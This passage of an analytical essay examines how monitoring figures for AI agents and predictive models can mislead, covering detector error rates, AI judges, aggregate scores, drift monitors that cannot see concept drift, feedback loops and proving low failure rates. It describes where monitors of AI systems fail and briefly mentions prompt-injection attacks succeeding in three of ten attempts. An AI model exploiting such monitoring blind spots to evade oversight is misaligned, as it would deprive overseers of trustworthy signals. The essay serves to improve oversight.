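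The company can estimate r, the share of faulty drafts that reviewers catch, by planting errors. Suppose it adds 50 drafts with known mistakes to the queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from going out, and reviewers catch ten. Then r is about 20%. With an override rate of 2%, q, the share of drafts that contain errors, is about 10%, and about 8% of all drafts go out with an uncaught error. The estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones, and on reviewers not knowing which drafts are tests. It is still far more informative than the override rate alone.

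Morgan (2026) proposes a layered architecture for governing AI systems and includes refusal rates, policy violations and unusual delays among the signals to watch. Each alert must go to a named person with a duty to investigate, which would help with alerts that nobody reads. However, the proposal is conceptual and has not been tested in a real company. A named person who sees an override rate of 2% still can't tell which situation produced it, so that person also needs the authority to order the check in the last column of the table.

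Incident counts from outside the company also depend on what gets reported. At the NIST workshops on monitoring, which Rao and colleagues summarise, one participant said that incident monitoring relies heavily on news coverage. If so, the number of known incidents with a product could fall because journalists had lost interest in it. Other participants pointed out that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Public incident databases also differ in what they count as an incident.

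Participants also brought up the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easy to get. The governance signals that a company can easily compute tend to describe the software. The median approval time probably matters less than whether anyone ever turned down a request to give the agent more permissions, but evidence of refusals is in meeting notes and email threads.

### When the detector makes mistakes

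Many of these figures rely on software to classify violations, and software makes errors. Techzine reports figures from Codenotary, which sells AgentMon, a monitoring platform for AI agents. AgentMon monitors more than three million agent interactions a day for corporate customers and flags about 7% of them for a security, compliance or operational problem. Techzine describes these roughly 210,000 daily interactions as potentially unsafe or non-compliant, but gives no error rates for the detector.

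Two error rates matter here. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of harmless interactions that it leaves alone. If p is the true share of problems, the flagged share f contains correct flags and false alarms:

f = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

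Epidemiologists use this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It assumes that the detector is more likely to flag a real problem than a harmless interaction. If the detector flags 7% of interactions, the estimated share with real problems varies widely across error rates that all look acceptable or nearly acceptable.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share of problems | Problems per day among 3 million |
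|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 95% | 2.4% | about 71,000 |
| 90% | 99% | 6.7% | about 202,000 |
| 50% | 99% | 12.2% | about 367,000 |

If the detector's specificity were 93%, it would wrongly flag 7% of harmless interactions, which would account for every flag Codenotary counted even if the customers' agents had done nothing wrong. With a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 90%, about 63,500 of the 210,000 daily flags would be correct and about 146,500 would be false alarms. If the detector instead misses half of the real problems but rarely raises a false alarm, the true number is well above the reported one. Readers therefore can't tell from the count alone whether it overstates the number of real problems or far understates it.

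Codenotary or its customers could estimate how often the detector is wrong by having people check a random sample of flagged interactions and another of unflagged ones. A security team that investigates alerts already checks flagged interactions, which shows how many flags are false alarms but not what the detector missed. If even 1% of the unflagged interactions were real problems, the detector would be missing nearly 28,000 a day.

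A company can follow the trend in flags instead of the level if the detector's error rates stay fixed, because they then affect only the scale of the change. At 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a fall in flags from 7% to 6% means that real problems fell by about 1.2 percentage points. But error rates tend to change when a vendor updates the detector or when customers give agents new work. For example, a detector that looks for passwords will probably raise more false alarms once software developers start using it, because their test files contain many fake ones.

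Codenotary's total also combines very different risks. Its list of observed risks includes leaked passwords and health records, attempts to act outside approved limits, and the use of too many tokens, the units of text that a model processes and customers pay for. Even with a perfect detector, a customer whose agent wastes money and one whose agent leaks medical files could both report 7%.

### AI models as judges

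Companies increasingly use a language model to read a conversation or log and decide whether the agent broke a rule, a method known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Like any other detector, the judge can have poor sensitivity and specificity.

Dai and colleagues tested two AI readers on altered agent logs. The lenient reader caught 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones, while the strict reader caught 85% and wrongly flagged 42%. If one in ten logs were altered, the lenient reader would flag about 9% of all logs and the strict reader about 46%. If none were altered, they would flag 5% and 42%. Two companies with identical logs could therefore publish very different figures just because they chose different readers.

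The correction formula can bring both readers back to the true 10%, but it needs precise error rates, and the closer a judge comes to guessing, the more precise they have to be. Dai and colleagues measured the strict reader's false alarms on 115 original logs, which leaves a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points either way. With that range in the formula, the corrected estimate runs from zero to about 25%. The figures also apply only to spotting altered logs. Anyone using a judge to look for breaches of a privacy policy has to measure its error rates for that task, on examples with known answers.

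Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces the effect of random errors but not systematic ones. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* distinguishes random errors, which make repeated measurements inconsistent and lower a measure's reliability, from systematic errors, which lower its validity. A judge that scores polite wording as compliance will do so on every run, and its consistency may even make people trust it more.

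A second evaluation doesn't necessarily help either. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks that use an AI judge with benchmarks that score answers in other ways. Shared use of a judge strongly predicted that two benchmarks would rank models alike (coefficient 0.526), whereas a shared topic had no positive effect. When they split the scoring methods into three groups, a shared topic did matter (0.138), but a shared method mattered about twice as much (0.275). If two dashboards that rely on AI judges both show that an agent follows the rules, the matching results may reflect the judges more than the agent. Agreement between an AI judge and a person who reads the same emails would be better evidence.

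### What a single score hides

A company with twenty signals will want to combine them into one number for its board. A simulation in *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (Itkin, 2026) illustrates what an overall figure can leave out. It models an online platform with 240 users in six communities. Each user produces harmless, productive or dangerous content. A regulator punishes users to limit risky behaviour, but it sees only an automatic classifier's labels, never the content's true type. About 28 "bridge" users link communities that otherwise have little contact. The users learn from rewards and punishments over 500 steps.

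Itkin compared four classifiers: a perfect one, a moderately noisy one, one with many false alarms, and one that often misses dangerous content. Each condition ran 50 times with different random seeds. Average usefulness, the mean payoff across all users, was 2.213 with the perfect classifier and 2.216 with the one that raised many false alarms. The share of users whom the regulator punished didn't differ detectably either. But the classifier with many false alarms wrongly marked 23% of the bridge users as dangerous, and every error rate that Itkin examined differed clearly between the conditions. A "governance loss", which combines missed danger at the bridges, wrongly suppressed bridge users and the cost of enforcement, also differed clearly, rising from 0.039 to 0.088.

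The paper claims more than these results support. Its abstract warns that a moderation system can do well on every standard accuracy metric while harming bridge users. But the difference also appeared in the false-alarm and miss rates for the whole population. The errors didn't concentrate on bridge users, because the classifier's error rates depended only on the type of content. In the base model, 35% of users are harmless and 45% are productive. The classifier with many false alarms marks 20% of the harmless users and 35% of the productive ones as dangerous. It therefore flags 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.35, or about 23%, of all users by mistake, the same share as among bridge users.

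The published formula also makes the flat usefulness score less surprising. A label changes a user's chance of punishment only through an extra multiplier for bridge users whom the classifier marks as dangerous, so most labels have no effect. Itkin calls the demonstration a proof of concept, which seems fair.

The simulation still suggests that a count of blocked actions can miss changes in the quality of decisions. Its equivalent of that count, the share of users punished, stayed level while the quality of the labels changed completely. Error rates exposed the problem, but calculating them requires knowing the right answers. In a simulation, every user's true type is known, whereas a company has to pay people to check, and for some decisions the right answer arrives late or never.

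Itkin also tested the assumption behind the governance loss, that errors on bridge users do more damage. In the basic model, dangerous content had the same effect wherever it started. When the simulation let such content spread from user to user, starting with the bridge users raised its peak share from 37% to 56% in one setting. But starting with other users who had equally many connections raised it to 55%, so the increase came from the number of connections rather than the bridge position. Any weighted score contains assumptions about which failures matter most, and Itkin found this one to be partly wrong.

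In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) propose reducing the evidence further, to passes and fails. They attach each trust claim to a tree of objectives, risks and tests, and each test produces a stream of passes and fails. The software calculates the pass rate, takes weighted averages up the tree, and compares the result at each level with a threshold set by the company. It then rates the claim at the top green, amber or red.

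They have practical reasons for this. Companies may run hundreds of agents, some of which exist for only seconds, and there aren't enough auditors to review each one by hand. The evidence also comes in forms that can't be added together directly, such as logs, attack tests and access settings. Lupo and colleagues compare their method to a supermarket bill, which uses a common unit to total different goods. Because the calculation stays the same when the rules change, a company could use it for both Australian guidelines and European law. These are good arguments for a common format, but it is less clear that they justify the average.

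Their main example is an invented firm that uses Microsoft 365 Copilot and a custom agent. The claim is that the system protects data and resists attacks throughout its life. Four tests of data protection give a weighted score of 85%. Three tests of resistance to attack give 77%, which is below the required 80%. The worst result comes from an automated attack tool, which succeeded in three of ten attempts to plant malicious instructions. Data protection has a weight of 0.6 and resistance to attack 0.4, so the total is

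0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.77 = 0.818.

The board's threshold is 80%, and the claim comes out as "Green with Exceptions".

In the average, a high score on one test can offset a low score on another. One of the data tests measures how many files carry a sensitivity label, and the firm scores 78% on it. If the firm labelled every file, its total would still be above 80% even if attacks succeeded 62% of the time. Labelling files is worthwhile, but it doesn't stop anyone from hijacking the agent. A supermarket bill can add apples and soap because both are priced in money, but file labels and resistance to attack have no common unit.

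Lupo and colleagues recognise that an average may hide failures. In their design, each failed branch creates an exception record and a duty to fix the problem, and the exception stays visible beside the overall colour. This safeguard helps someone who opens the full report. It is weaker for a regulator or a customer further up the chain, because the paper also proposes combining the results of many systems into one picture of a company and then of an industry. Oddly, when the researchers scored their own framework against thirteen others, they used rules that prevent strength in one area from making up for weakness in another, which would have turned the invented firm's claim red.

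Morgan's architecture rates each control separately as "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported". This keeps more information than a pass or a fail, though "partially supported" could describe both a minor gap in the paperwork and an agent that obeys a third of its attackers. A company that needs a single colour rating for its board could instead report the worst result among its most important tests. The board would get red ratings more often, and would know which branch caused them.

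### Low injury rates at Texas City

The best-known case of a company trusting the wrong safety figure comes from oil refining. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five US refineries, and the panel published its report in January 2007.

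BP had tracked injuries carefully, and the panel found that the company had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Injury rates mostly reflect personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. Process safety means keeping dangerous substances inside the equipment, and depends on things like valve maintenance, working alarms and sound start-up procedures. A refinery can therefore have few injuries while its pipes are corroding.

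In construct validity terms, the injury rate underrepresented safety, because it counted frequent minor accidents and contained almost no information about rare disasters. It could mislead without being falsified. More precise injury statistics would, if anything, have made matters worse by adding to the company's confidence. A count of blocked actions could likewise contain little information about serious failures of an AI agent, since the filter blocks many small, familiar violations and the agent may do its worst damage through actions that every rule permits.

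Texas City also had a simpler telemetry failure. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that a level indicator showed the liquid in a tower falling while the tower was overfilling. Operators had a live reading of the right quantity, but it was wrong, so instruments need to be checked even when the measure is valid.

The Baker panel recommended that BP use both leading and lagging indicators of process safety. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as fires and leaks. A leading indicator measures the condition of the safeguards before anything goes wrong, such as the share of safety inspections that are overdue. Lagging indicators are closer to the harm itself, but for a rare disaster they stay at zero until it happens. Leading indicators give a reading every week, but they are useful only if the safeguard prevents the harm.

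For the email agent, leading indicators could include the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the number of permissions that nobody has reviewed this year, and how long alerts go unanswered. Lagging indicators could include wrong delivery dates that reached a supplier and confidential files sent to the wrong address. Some signals fit both groups. A blocked action comes after a failure in the agent but before any harm to the supplier, so whether it is leading or lagging depends on which failure the company wants to track.

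The UK Health and Safety Executive's 2006 guide *Developing Process Safety Indicators* recommends pairing a leading indicator with a lagging one for each important safeguard, so that each provides a check on the other. This check matters more for companies that run AI agents than for refineries. Refineries have decades of accident investigations to show which safeguards matter, while these companies have very little such evidence, so their choice of leading indicators is closer to guesswork. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors planted in emails to suppliers, but suppliers still report wrong dates every week. Either the planted errors are probably easier to spot than the real ones, or some emails are going out without review. The company has to find out which before it shows the 90% figure to anyone.

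## What can be known before the outcomes arrive?

A reviewer could check the email agent's work fairly easily by comparing the date in an email with the delivery schedule. But a lender finds out whether it should have approved a loan only when the borrower repays or stops paying. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts that wait at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. For card fraud the wait is 30 to 180 days, and reports of suspected money laundering can take years to resolve. In the meantime, the lender keeps using its model, and its dashboard can show only the model's inputs and outputs.

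### Covariate shift and concept drift

Imagine a model that uses an applicant's income to estimate how likely they are to default. Last year 20% of low-income borrowers, 10% of middle-income borrowers and 4% of high-income borrowers defaulted, and the model forecasts exactly these rates.

A covariate shift is a change in the inputs alone. If the lender now advertises to students, for example, more of its applicants will have low incomes, but each may be no more likely to default than last year's low earners. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcomes. If interest rates rise, the same kinds of people may apply as before but default more often at every income level.

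Banks commonly watch for such changes with the population stability index (PSI). They sort applicants into bins and compare each bin's share now (p) with its share in a reference period (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q).

Suppose the advertising raises the share of low incomes from 25% to 50%, while middle incomes fall from 50% to 35% and high incomes from 25% to 15%. Then

PSI = 0.25 × ln 2 − 0.15 × ln 0.7 − 0.10 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.17 + 0.05 + 0.05 ≈ 0.28.

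Two identical distributions give zero, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift.

| | Low, middle and high incomes among applicants | Default rate in each group | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 25%, 50%, 25% | 20%, 10%, 4% | 11% | 11% | – |
| More students apply | 50%, 35%, 15% | 20%, 10%, 4% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.28 |
| Interest rates rise | 25%, 50%, 25% | 30%, 15%, 6% | 11% | 16.5% | 0 |

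The index triggers an alarm when the forecasts are still correct, and it stays at zero when the model underestimates defaults by a third.

Banks know about this weakness. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) explains that banks use such measures because they can check a scorecard's accuracy only after the outcome period ends. It warns that a scorecard for debt collection may look stable while inflation or higher interest rates make customers less able to pay. Alarms over harmless changes are also common. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a change in distribution was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered in practice.

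### Why adding monitors doesn't help

The zero in the last row is not a peculiarity of the PSI. Let X be the inputs and f(X) the model's output. Any monitor that works without outcomes computes some quantity T from X and f(X). As long as nobody changes the model, f(X) depends only on X, so T does too. If the inputs keep the same distribution, T keeps the same distribution, however much the link between inputs and outcomes has changed. For any alarm based on T,

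P(alarm | link changed) = P(alarm | nothing changed).

A monitor that raises a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months will therefore also raise one in 5% of months with this kind of concept drift. A more sensitive threshold raises both figures equally. Combining fifty monitors doesn't help either, because their combined output is still a function of X. A dashboard with no alarms is equally likely with or without the change, so it isn't evidence against the change.

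Solozobov makes the same argument but suggests that disagreement between several models might expose concept drift when the inputs look stable. That can work if someone has retrained one of the models on recent outcomes. If all the models are fixed, their disagreement also depends only on the inputs, so it can reveal only input changes that other monitors missed.

A test can miss some changes in the data even when the outcomes are available. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) studies a test that scores how well each new pair of input and outcome fits the earlier data. It constructs a family of changes in which average inputs and average outcomes shift together, in the proportion that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. These changes are less worrying for a lender, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same and the forecasts remain correct.

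The argument about T makes the strict assumption that the inputs don't change at all. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors that work without outcomes rely on the inputs often changing at the same time as the link between inputs and outcomes. For example, a recession makes borrowers more likely to default and also changes who applies for loans. How much these detectors catch is therefore an empirical question.

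*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) compared a model's average uncertainty, which can be measured without outcomes, with its real error rate, calculated from correct answers that had been held back. The model was trained on January data from Telegram, a messaging service, and left unchanged until May. From January to February, the error rate rose from 13% to 24%, and uncertainty rose from 0.212 to 0.232. From March to May, the error rate rose again, from 27.5% to 34.6%, but uncertainty fell slightly, from 0.247 to 0.242. Someone monitoring only uncertainty would have been correctly warned in February but wrongly reassured from March to May. On data from Reddit, uncertainty and the error rate rose together more consistently over five years.

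### The Lending Club study

Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested outcome-free monitoring on 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club, issued between 2008 and 2018. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and applied it to each later year. Four monitors compared the inputs, the model's scores, its uncertainty and its confidence with preset thresholds. He then altered copies of the data in three ways, mostly with larger changes in later years, and recorded how much each alteration changed each monitor's reading.

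| Injected change | Input PSI | Score PSI | Combined severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in three inputs, including income | Up to +1.84 | Up to +0.92 | +0.167 in 2011, otherwise no change |
| The same noise, with 2 to 20% of outcomes reversed | Identical to the row above | Identical to the row above | Identical to the row above |
| Inputs untouched, with 3 to 25% of outcomes reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

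The zeros follow from the design. The third change affects only the outcomes, which the monitors never read, so the result was predictable before the program ran. Solozobov accepts this and fairly calls the test a structural verification, since it checks that no outcomes leaked into the monitors by accident. He reports the same pattern for a set of 590,540 online transactions, but the same logic guarantees it there, so the second dataset doesn't strengthen the finding.

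The combined severity score adds a fixed weight for each monitor that crosses its threshold. It was 0.583 in 2009 and 2010, 0.833 in 2011, and the maximum of 1.000 from 2012 onwards. Solozobov presents this rise as a basis for graduated responses, from closer monitoring to replacing the model. However, these scores are for the data before he injected any damage. The toolkit already rated every year from 2011 as "critical", and from 2012 further damage could not raise the score.

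The alarms may have been justified, since the default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017. But none of the study's four metrics measures the model's accuracy, so the results don't show whether its predictions got worse.

The individual monitors also seem less useful without the unaltered copy. In 2013, noise of two standard deviations raised the input PSI from 1.890 to 1.944 and the score PSI from 1.029 to 1.211. The uncertainty and confidence monitors moved slightly in the reassuring direction. Solozobov acknowledges that a real lender has no unaltered copy of its data for comparison.

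The study is a preprint by a single author, and its changes to the data are synthetic. A real recession doesn't add random noise to incomes or reverse defaults at random. Solozobov also notes that the first change isn't a pure covariate shift, because noise in the recorded income weakens its link with default. The study provides good evidence of what these monitors can't detect, but much less evidence of how often they would catch a failing model.

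### Outcomes that exist only for approved cases

Some outcomes never arrive. The Lending Club data contain only accepted loans, because nobody can default on a loan they didn't get. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where a label is the recorded outcome for a case. Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. It arises when doctors give the definitive test only to some patients and then judge a diagnostic method by those patients alone.

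Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 default. The lender can't tell from this 5% default rate how good the model is, because its records don't show how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted. If 5% of them would have, the model is no better than choosing applicants at random, but if half would have, it is very good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented how accurate and fair credit models were for all applicants.

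Retraining on the approved cases can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which the model accepts only one kind of applicant, and the recorded outcomes are then all positive. Each retraining moves the model towards the most extreme setting available, because the data can't include the cases that might contradict it.

The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can correct for selection under two assumptions. The first is that, among applicants with the same recorded details, approval does not depend on anything else that predicts the outcome. A loan officer breaks this assumption by rejecting someone who mentions in conversation that they are about to lose their job. The second is that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, which is false if a lender rejects everyone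 below a fixed score.

### Alerts that change the outcome

When a hospital uses a model to warn doctors, the model's accuracy is further obscured because the doctors act on the warnings and change the outcomes. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to go into shock. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would go into shock. The alerts are therefore right 40% of the time (their positive predictive value), and the model catches 40 of 50 cases, a sensitivity of 80%. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 30 cases, the hospital will record shock in only 10 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others. The alerts will then appear to be right 10% of the time, and the sensitivity will appear to be 50%.

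*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's measured performance falls as the treatment it prompts becomes more effective, because the treatment prevents the outcomes the model predicted. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports a simulation of this effect with a model whose real performance never changed. When alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and the positive predictive value about 65% below. A hospital that relied on these figures might switch off a model that was saving lives.

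Good performance figures can also mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that wants to reduce overtreatment. The centre gives radiotherapy only to the patients a model predicts will live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment die sooner. This matches the model's predictions, and the model distinguishes the two groups as well as before or better.

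Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. They also show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after its introduction, the model has changed nothing and so was useless for deciding on treatment. A trend in accuracy therefore can't show whether a model helps patients without information about how doctors use its predictions.

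The sepsis model sold by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, shows how hard this is to determine with real data. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers usually grade such models by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 for the first version over 38,455 hospitalisations, well below what Epic had reported. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version at four US health systems, over 227,091 hospital encounters.

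In the 2026 study, however, doctors were already receiving the new model's alerts. The definition of sepsis required signs of organ failure and orders for both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, and the patient may then be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. This would inflate the model's measured accuracy, whereas effective treatment lowered it in the shock example.

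Wong and colleagues acknowledge the risk and give two reasons to think it was small. Sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates at every site, and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old version. The steady rates make a large distortion unlikely, but they wouldn't show whether alerts shifted orders towards flagged patients and away from others. Any such shift would also favour the new version in the direct comparison, because the old one was running silently by then.

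### Ways to get the missing outcomes

The easiest remedy is to use an earlier outcome as a stand-in while waiting for the final one. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking a model of 30-day survival against survival after five days. A lender could look at missed payments in the first few months. This shortens the delay if the early outcome still predicts the final one, which a lender can confirm only on older loans. It doesn't help with rejected applicants.

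Newer detectors try to raise an alarm only for shifts that harm the model. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one, D3M, which checks whether plausible versions of the model disagree on new inputs. The paper offers guarantees of few false alarms for harmless shifts and reliable detection of harmful ones, "under certain assumptions". Since D3M uses no new outcomes, those assumptions have to exclude concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. D3M may well save a lender from investigating every advertising campaign, but it can't detect that borrowers with the same inputs have become less able to pay.

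Human review of a random sample avoids that blind spot where a person can recognise the right answer. If 10% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 400 gives an estimate with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The sample has to include cases that the monitors didn't flag. Reviewers can judge emails, and a physician's reading of the full chart is a better check on a sepsis diagnosis than a count of antibiotic orders, but no reviewer knows whether an applicant will default in two years. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with a similar problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for the clear cases and experts' guesses for the rest, and keeps the two groups separate. That is better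 than ignoring the unclear cases, but the experts may share the beliefs that led to the treatment decisions.

Where alerts change outcomes, checking the model only on untreated patients is misleading. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that these patients mostly have a low predicted risk, and that the mix of untreated patients keeps changing as doctors come to trust the model. In the paper's simulations, too much trust could also delay the discovery that the model had deteriorated.

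Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many cases the alerts prevented and add them back:

corrected predictive value = observed predictive value + prevented share of all patients / flagged share of all patients.

In the example with 1,000 patients, this gives 0.10 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.40, the true value. If the hospital wrongly believed that treatment had prevented only 15 cases, it would get 0.25. The estimate of prevented cases is reliable only if the hospital recorded everything that influences both treatment and outcome, which no test can confirm. The method also works only for a single yes-or-no prediction per patient. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) covers repeated visits, using models that estimate a patient's risk under different treatments, and applies them to records of four million people in the UK. The more flexible of these models assumes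 that researchers already know the causal structure.

Randomisation removes the need for most of these assumptions, but it costs money. A lender can approve a random 2% of the applicants it would normally reject. Out of 10,000 such applicants, that makes 200 loans. If 60 of them default, the lender learns that the default rate among rejected applicants is about 30%, give or take six percentage points. It still has to wait for the outcomes, and it bears any losses on those 60 loans.

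A hospital can likewise withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients, but Ansari and colleagues object that this may endanger those patients once doctors rely on the alerts. Balcarcel and colleagues discuss randomising whole wards or hospitals, which tests whether the model improves care, but such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish. These objections are serious, but the evidence from trials is hard to replace. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, conclude that evaluations without such data either estimate nothing meaningful, need strong assumptions, or only put a limit on the best case. A hospital could reduce the risk by running the trial when it first introduces a model, before anyone depends on the alerts.

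*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

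## How much trust does a record without incidents justify?

Suppose the agent that writes to suppliers has completed 10,000 sessions, and people have checked every email against the delivery schedule and found no mistakes. The company can work out how high the failure rate could be before such a clean record would be surprising, but it can't conclude that the agent never fails.

### The rule of three

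Let p be the chance that a session contains a failure. Assume that p is the same for every session and that sessions are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for another. The chance of n clean sessions in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, a run of 100 clean sessions would happen 37% of the time, so it is weak evidence against that rate. A run of 300 would happen only 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally take the rate that gives the clean record a 5% chance as the 95% upper bound:

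(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. The 10,000 clean sessions are consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, so a company that runs a million sessions a year could still have 300 failures in that time. Claiming a rate below one in a million requires about 3 million clean sessions, which would take more than eight years at 1,000 sessions a day.

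A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. To have a good chance of passing, the agent needs a true failure rate well below the claimed one. If its true rate is half the claimed one in a million, it will get through 3 million sessions without a failure only 22% of the time. If its true rate is a tenth of the claimed rate, it will pass 74% of the time.

### Proving very low failure rates

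Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing, so waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

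Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the need for very long testing. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers removed faults from a program one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing.

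They allowed one theoretical exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a computer gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. AI agents partly fit this description, because a company can run many copies at once. But someone also has to decide whether each output was right. If a reviewer needs one minute per email, reviewing 3 million emails takes 50,000 hours.

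Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior, a set of beliefs held before the test, and updates it with the results. To represent ignorance, they used a prior that treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After a failure-free period t₀, the chance of surviving a further period t is then

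t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so an agent with 10,000 clean sessions has only even odds of completing another 10,000 without a failure. It has a 91% chance of completing another 1,000 and a 1% chance of completing another million. The same prior also gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/n, which is how people often read the rule of three.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They therefore asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the person must already put the chance at 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points.

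Certification rules deal with this difficulty in different ways. Littlewood and Strigini quote civil aircraft guidelines that set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method gave trustworthy estimates. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, strongly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level. The standard also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

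*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries.

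Showing an improvement takes even longer. If driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. The comparison can also become outdated during the test, because the human death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

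### What conservative Bayesian inference adds

Engineers usually have evidence besides the operating record, such as a design review or laboratory tests. They might be 80% confident that the failure rate is below some figure but unable to assign a probability to every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference handles such partial knowledge by using whichever prior leads to the most pessimistic conclusion among all those that fit the stated belief (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

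Suppose the company wants to claim that its agent fails less than once in a million sessions. Call this limit c. Before the agent goes into use, engineers are confident to a degree θ that its failure rate is at most b, a stricter limit of one in ten million. Clean sessions favour low failure rates, so the most pessimistic prior makes the good and bad cases as similar as possible. It puts the whole of θ exactly at b and the rest just above c. After n clean sessions, the confidence that the claim holds is

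θ(1 − b)ⁿ / [θ(1 − b)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − c)ⁿ].

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most one in ten million | Clean sessions needed for 95% confidence in less than one in a million |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 214,000 |
| 95% | None |

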